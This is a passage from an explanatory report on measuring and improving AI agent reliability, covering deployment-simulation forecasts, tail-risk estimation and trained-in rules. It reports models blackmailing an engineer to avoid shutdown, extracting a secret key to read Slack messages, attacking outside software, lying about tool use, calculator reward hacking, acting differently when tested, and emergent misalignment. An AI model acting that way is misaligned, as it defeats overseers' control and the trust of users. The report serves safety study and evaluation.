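With the corrected formula, average consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the team suggests this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. This score also covers actions and costs.

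Some aspects of reliability clearly improved, including calibration. After every task, the team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench.

An agent can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't help identify which cases will fail. To pass doubtful refunds to staff, the shop would need the agent to report lower confidence on the cases it gets wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better at this than older ones and were sometimes worse.

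The latest models also broke markedly fewer rules on τ-bench, where another model searched each transcript for violations such as unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks and wrong amounts. Severe violations were rare, and incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common kind. However, with 26 tasks and five runs each, a violation that happens once in 1,000 conversations would probably not appear.

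The team concludes that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast arises because a third of the reliability score measures how well agents cope with faults, changed data formats and rewording. Every model already scored at least 0.84 on that part, so there was little room to improve. The slow progress on consistency is stronger evidence for the team's conclusion.

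Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and relied on a model to judge violations. They also warn that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. In an audit, they found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions, for example from copies of the benchmark online, and they blocked the routes they found before publishing the final results.

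In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the table above suggest that later models still show a gap between occasional and dependable success, at least on difficult tasks.

### What determinism would fix

Exact replay would make mistakes much easier to investigate. If the agent wrongly requested a $240 refund yesterday, an engineer could replay the conversation to find the step where it went wrong, change one sentence of the system prompt, and know that any difference in the next replay came from that sentence. Without exact replay, the engineer would need many runs before and after the change to tell its effect from chance.

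To replay a run, the shop would need batch-invariant software. It would also have to save every tool result and web page the agent received, and run the same model on the same hardware and software. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers may update a model without changing its name.

Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the main goal. A tester who runs each prompt once at temperature zero can miss dangerous replies that appear only occasionally under sampling. They would rather have stable probabilities and stable meaning, even if the exact words vary. This is a good argument against testing each prompt only once, but not against repeatability. The software that LMSYS describes accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices for one request, so a tester can use a thousand seeds to explore the range of replies and still reproduce any one of them exactly.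 Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism helps attackers, because a harmful prompt that works once will then work every time.

Making the agent deterministic does not make it better at handling a new or reworded message. Suppose a million customers each word their complaint differently, and each message has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a $240 refund request. The shop can expect about 1,000 such requests. If it gives each message its own fixed seed, it can still expect about 1,000, but the same messages will produce them on every replay.

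## Estimating how often a model will misbehave before it is released

Before the shop moves its agent to a new model, it wants to know how many oversized refund requests to expect. It needs to estimate the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of responses in a given body of traffic that show a defined unwanted behaviour. The shop can run the new model on test conversations and count the failures, but with a good model the count is often zero.

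### What a clean test rules out

In the earlier example, 3,000 conversations without a failure gave 95% confidence that the shop's failure rate was below about one in 1,000. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because 95% confidence leaves 5%, or one in 20.

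Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. A service with a million requests a day could have anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean tests.

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data labels would do, the model falsified none, so the rule puts the rate for that prompt below 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without those few sentences of explanation, the model falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times that limit.

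The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one complaint about a coat reveal little about how the model handles lost parcels. And the grader, whether a person or another model, has to detect each failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

Most safety tests are deliberately unlike ordinary use. Developers collect prompts that made earlier models misbehave, or write new ones to provoke a particular failure, because a random sample would contain few difficult cases. The Astra card warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic. Such tests can show that a failure is possible and whether a new model handles the same prompts better than an old one, but not how often customers will encounter the failure.

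### Near misses as evidence

Some tests that pass come much closer to failing than others, but a pass-or-fail count doesn't record the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses those near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test itself. The method relies on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response to a particular request shows a defined behaviour. One request might produce the behaviour once in 100 tries and another once in a billion, but both will probably pass if the tester samples only one response to each.

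A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same request and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, it is faster to multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the sentence. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, mainly used the faster method.

Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To forecast how fast the maximum grows, the team first turns each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

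```
score = -log(-log p)
```

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ becomes −2.22 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. A forecast made in scores always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next, let S be the share of requests that exceed a given score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that these values tend towards one of three patterns. The team assumes the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, log S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises, at least among the highest scores:

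```
log S = a × score + b        (a is negative)
```

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q be the score that only one request in n exceeds. The share S at that point is 1/n, which gives:

```
log(1/n) = aQ + b
-log n   = aQ + b
Q        = -(log n + b) / a
```

The paper's version of the last line has log n − b, which is a sign error. The team converts Q back to a probability by reversing the two logarithms: p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

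In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 test requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in a typical batch of 100 has one of 10⁻⁶. These two points give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For 100,000 requests, log n is about 11.5, so Q is about −1.41 and the predicted elicitation probability of the worst request is about 0.017.

A straight-line fit can be extrapolated without logarithms, because each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here that factor is two-thirds, which takes the exponent from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases take it to −2.67 and then −1.78, and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ is about 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the same example would give 99.6%.

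So a behaviour with at most a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring on any test request would have about a one-in-60 chance on the request most likely to trigger it in the larger deployment. A test that sampled one response per request would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

The total risk across all requests matters as well as the risk from the worst one, because small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their own data that the overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a failure.

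### How well the extrapolation works

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of harmful chemical or biological information, and measured how likely four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were to reveal the information in response to each request. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests was to elicit it.

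The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the team went from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or about 250-fold. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

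Those tests mostly concerned one exact sentence, but a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts were off by about 1.5-fold on average. This looks much better than the earlier results, but the probabilities were high enough to show up in a few hundred samples, which leaves less room for a large error.

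The method also worked on requests not designed as attacks. The team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and used multiple-choice questions to check whether any of them led the model to prefer options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, modestly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

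A forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which requests happen to be in the sample. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while large services handle billions of requests. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and customers find new uses, but leave the effect of both for later work.

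Estimating the probabilities can take a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut called importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal signals to create a less safe version, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million in the real model and one in 100 in the altered one. About 10 of 1,000 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, because the real model is 10,000 times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 10 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. It takes 1,000 samples instead of several million. The method estimates the probability for one request at a time, so the developer still needs a realistic set of requests.

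### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company that already runs a popular model has real requests in its logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these requests to forecast how its next model will behave. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
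2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the resulting list, another model with fixed grading instructions labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

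The last step makes the forecast checkable, which is unusual in safety testing. A score on a set of hard prompts cannot be checked this way because it does not predict anything in particular.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate speech or help with violence, and nine cover conduct such as inventing the results of a tool call. The study excluded business accounts, the developer interface, users who had not agreed to share their data, and conversations with file attachments. The results therefore apply better to ordinary chat than to a product like the shop's.

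Each simulation covers a single reply, and the earlier turns come from the old model, so the method would miss a problem that builds up over many of the new model's own replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though an agent's run is usually much longer than a chat.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

Knowing whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

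These percentages come from just 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the existing tests 7. Three of the six misses by the existing tests were in one category, extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests could not register any change. If smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. The simulation probably does predict better, but the gap may be smaller than in the headline figures.

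The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the range, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
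|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation was wrong about fabricated facts, which are claims that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It predicted that their rate would fall by about half, but the rate rose.

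Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but less accurate overall. The overall score gives most weight to large errors in common categories, so it depends mainly on a few of those errors. Excluding the fabricated facts category would have made the simulation the more accurate forecast overall, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

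A forecast of no change is hard to beat when most rates barely change, but it can never predict an increase. The simulation was closer than this forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. This only partly supports using the simulation, because a developer cannot know before release which categories will change. If the simulation predicts that a rate will double, the developer has to decide whether the increase reflects a real change in the model or an error in the simulation.

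The timing of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 predictions before the release in March 2026. It then improved its software and registered new ones in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It later found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and correcting them made the simulation look less impressive. The paper reports all three versions, and the simulation did not clearly beat the assumption of no change in any of them.

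### The calculator problem

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers intended.

When the team later applied its audit to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, even though the replayed conversations came from an earlier model. OpenAI could have known about the problem before the release. This is the best evidence that a replay can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the team discovered in hindsight.

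Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users have started to send different messages. To separate these causes, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations from its own release. This removed the difference in messages, so any remaining error had to come from the environment. The team measured the effect of the change in messages by comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations.

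Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was using different software from the kind that serves real users. They have since corrected this, and if they are right about the cause, later forecasts should avoid the worst errors.

The small effect of traffic is encouraging, but it was measured between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released only about three months apart and used for similar things. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. The rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted its system prompts. A developer should therefore replay the most recent conversations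 it has.

### Tests that models can recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, more tests will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developers don't want.

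To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

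Replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real ones, since they mostly were. OpenAI puts the share that the model classified as tests at 5.1%.

These figures show what a model can detect when asked. To see whether it also thinks about testing unprompted, the team searched its written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about grading or oversight more generally in 62% and 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The search would miss such thoughts if the model didn't write them down.

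### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat requires only the text. To replay a refund conversation, the shop would also need an order database and a payment service that respond as the real ones did. It could not connect the new model to the live versions, because the test might issue real refunds.

Williams and colleagues deal with this by having another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. For each tool call, the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only network services.

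To check realism, the team showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated ending to the same run and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulations were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past work, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the original runs. This is a good sign, but a simulation can pass the judge's test and still omit the rare tool failure that provokes bad behaviour.

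OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the Astra card, the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

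A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but there are other reasons to doubt the improvement. The grader relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than Sol's. Part of the improvement could therefore be due to the grader missing some of Astra's misbehaviour. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier study, fooling the judge 42.6% of the time.

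Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which a mix of models had done. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Apollo found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of its own test runs, depending on the setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

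### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. Their estimated misbehaviour rates were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

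Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more OpenAI models, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, since the rates span four orders of magnitude. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about the real rate when given WildChat messages, which people wrote before the model existed.

In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that gap, because the average error across all the conduct categories was only 3.6-fold. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent run, so it is a poor substitute for the shop's own logs.

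Outsiders also cannot read the private reasoning of most commercial models. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. For 11 models, their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Ordinary chats may therefore carry information about serious risks. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as complying too readily, rather than the rare and serious ones it was built to find.

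### Rare failures and new ones

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and the developer would need to replay about 30 million to raise that chance to 95%. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure in one message in 10 million would have happened about 260 times a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

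The limit is higher for failures nobody has thought to look for, because a single odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. For a known failure with a reliable grader, the rule of three would give a limit of about one in 230,000 from the same sample.

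*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists nine recent attempts to estimate how often rarer events occur, including the tail fit and importance sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest combining such methods with replay. A developer would over-sample risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the over-sampling. This could extend the forecasts to much rarer failures if the old conversations contain something that can trigger them.

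Replaying past conversations sometimes cannot show how often a model will misbehave after release. Suppose a shop gives its new agent a tool for changing delivery addresses. The agent could now send a customer's coat to a thief, which was not possible in any of last month's conversations, so replaying more of them would not help estimate how often it will happen.

Targeted tests can reach such situations. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that were very hard to solve by permitted means, in an environment that appeared to have internet access by accident. According to the Astra card, the model took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The replayed coding tasks had given no sign of such attacks.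 But the institute chose the scenario because similar incidents had already happened, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in real use.

A developer with good logs can now forecast the rate of common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, usually to within a factor of two or three. It has to extrapolate the rates of rare failures, and those estimates can be off by more than a factor of ten. It may have no data to extrapolate from when the behaviour depends on a new tool or a new kind of request.

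## Rules trained into the model

The shop's tests can estimate how often the agent will request too large a refund, but they don't make those requests less frequent. One way to do that is to train the $100 limit into the model. This in-model guardrail works only when the model follows it, and the model learns to follow it from a limited set of examples.

### From a written rule to changed parameters

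To train a rule into a model, the developer first has to turn the rule into example texts or scores. Instruction tuning uses example responses, so the company that supplies the shop's model might gather 5,000 complaints and pair each with a reply that offers at most $100.

A model's constitution is a written set of principles for how it should behave. Ramnauth and colleagues describe one way of training with it, in which the model criticises and revises its own replies in light of the principles, and the developer uses the results as training data.

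In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much each one counts.

The algorithm tries to raise an average score:

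```
average score = mean over training prompts x of
                [ sum over replies y of P(y | x) × r(x, y) ]
```

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the score for that reply. Suppose that for one complaint the model offers $100 with probability 0.98, which scores 1, and requests a $240 refund with probability 0.02, which scores −10. The average score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. Training can raise it towards 1 by shifting probability from the refund request to the offer.

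This pressure weakens as the failure becomes rarer, because the algorithm learns only from replies the model produces during training. Once the $240 request has a probability of one in 100,000, a batch of 20,000 sampled replies has an 82% chance of containing no such request, in which case the algorithm has nothing to penalise.

### What the examples leave open

The formula covers only the training prompts. Suppose every complaint in the training set names the sum the customer wants. One model might learn never to refund more than $100, while another learns to offer $100 whenever a customer names a larger sum. Both get the same score on every training example. They differ when the owner of the $240 coat writes "just give me my money back" without naming a sum.

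More examples would help the supplier rule out the second model, but only if the two rules give different answers on some of them. The most serious cases are also the hardest to collect. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real-world data on robots rarely include catastrophic failures, so training covers them worst.

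Training on refunds can also change how the model answers questions about sizing or poetry, because the same parameters produce all of its replies. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a reward had unintended effects.

### Flattery and goblins

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

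The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favour a flattering reply over an honest one. Suppose the flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than the honest one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores 0.05 higher overall. If they count 0.8 times as much, the flattering reply scores 0.10 higher. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy throughout.

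The results of OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The second case was harmless but is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, the company traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

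The reward for sounding nerdy was the main cause of the goblin and gremlin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour responses that mentioned these creatures over other responses to the same task. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI also found many responses with these mentions in the training data for GPT-5.5, so the habit could pass from one model to the next.

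OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, so it had to add an instruction about goblins to the prompt of its coding agent. A slight increase in an agent's willingness to bend a refund policy would be much harder to spot than an odd word, which is easy to count once somebody notices it.

### Emergent misalignment

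Experiments have produced striking examples of unintended generalisation. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each example response contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans.

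The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the examples imply, since an assistant that adds flaws to a user's program without saying so appears malicious.

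Inspecting the training data may not reveal such a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned.

The effect is more common with some questions and models than with others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team had chosen its eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with two training runs each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others did in one run.

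They also found that the models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from tests on one 32-billion-parameter model that stopping early was unlikely to work. The newer study covers more models and gives good reason to try it. But to know when to stop, the developer needs a test that detects the side effect. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025.

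A single misalignment rate can also be misleading. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate often differed widely in which kinds they showed. The paper also cites evidence that after some remedies, a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

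Researchers still disagree about why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. One theory is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from human writing, which the narrow training strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this theory. It identifies a set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Blocking those directions during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

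*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and argues that researchers should study the effect as generalisation from data. The two views may be compatible, since those directions could be part of how models generalise.

Early evidence suggests that developers could predict some of these effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. For now, developers still have to train and test the model to find out.

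### Training that carried over to new situations

Generalisation can also help the developer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a serious fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed somebody for a crime.

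The team attributes this mainly to a gap in training. Almost all the safety examples were ordinary chats, while the scenarios involved an agent with tools. Without relevant examples, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name, which suggests the trained behaviour was partly tied to the name.

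The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average misbehaviour rate in the three scenarios.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
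| An AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of scenarios and looked much less like the test, but it worked as well. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the replies mattered a lot.

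Training directly on scenarios like the test led to low rates of misbehaviour on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also made the misbehaviour rate fall faster, even though the model had no reason to use the tools.

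This is good evidence that training can improve behaviour in situations unlike the examples, but it comes from the company that makes the models, and most of it concerns two of its older models. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests is not a guarantee, and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

Evaluation awareness may also affect such scores. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's alignment tests until researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, which raised the rate of misalignment to about 8%. Anthropic had pretrained the models in the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it, but they might still have recognised it as artificial.

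Sonnet 4.5 also shows how narrow the benefit of training can be. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those examples. Some of the difference may be due to the newer methods Anthropic had used on Opus 4.5, but developers still have to measure how widely the effect of any training applies.

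### Why nobody can check the rule by reading the model

To check a trained-in rule without relying on tests, an engineer would need an exact statement of the rule and a way to find out whether the parameters implement it. A refund limit is easy to state exactly, but "Do not give harmful advice" is hard to because harm depends on who is asking and on values people disagree about.

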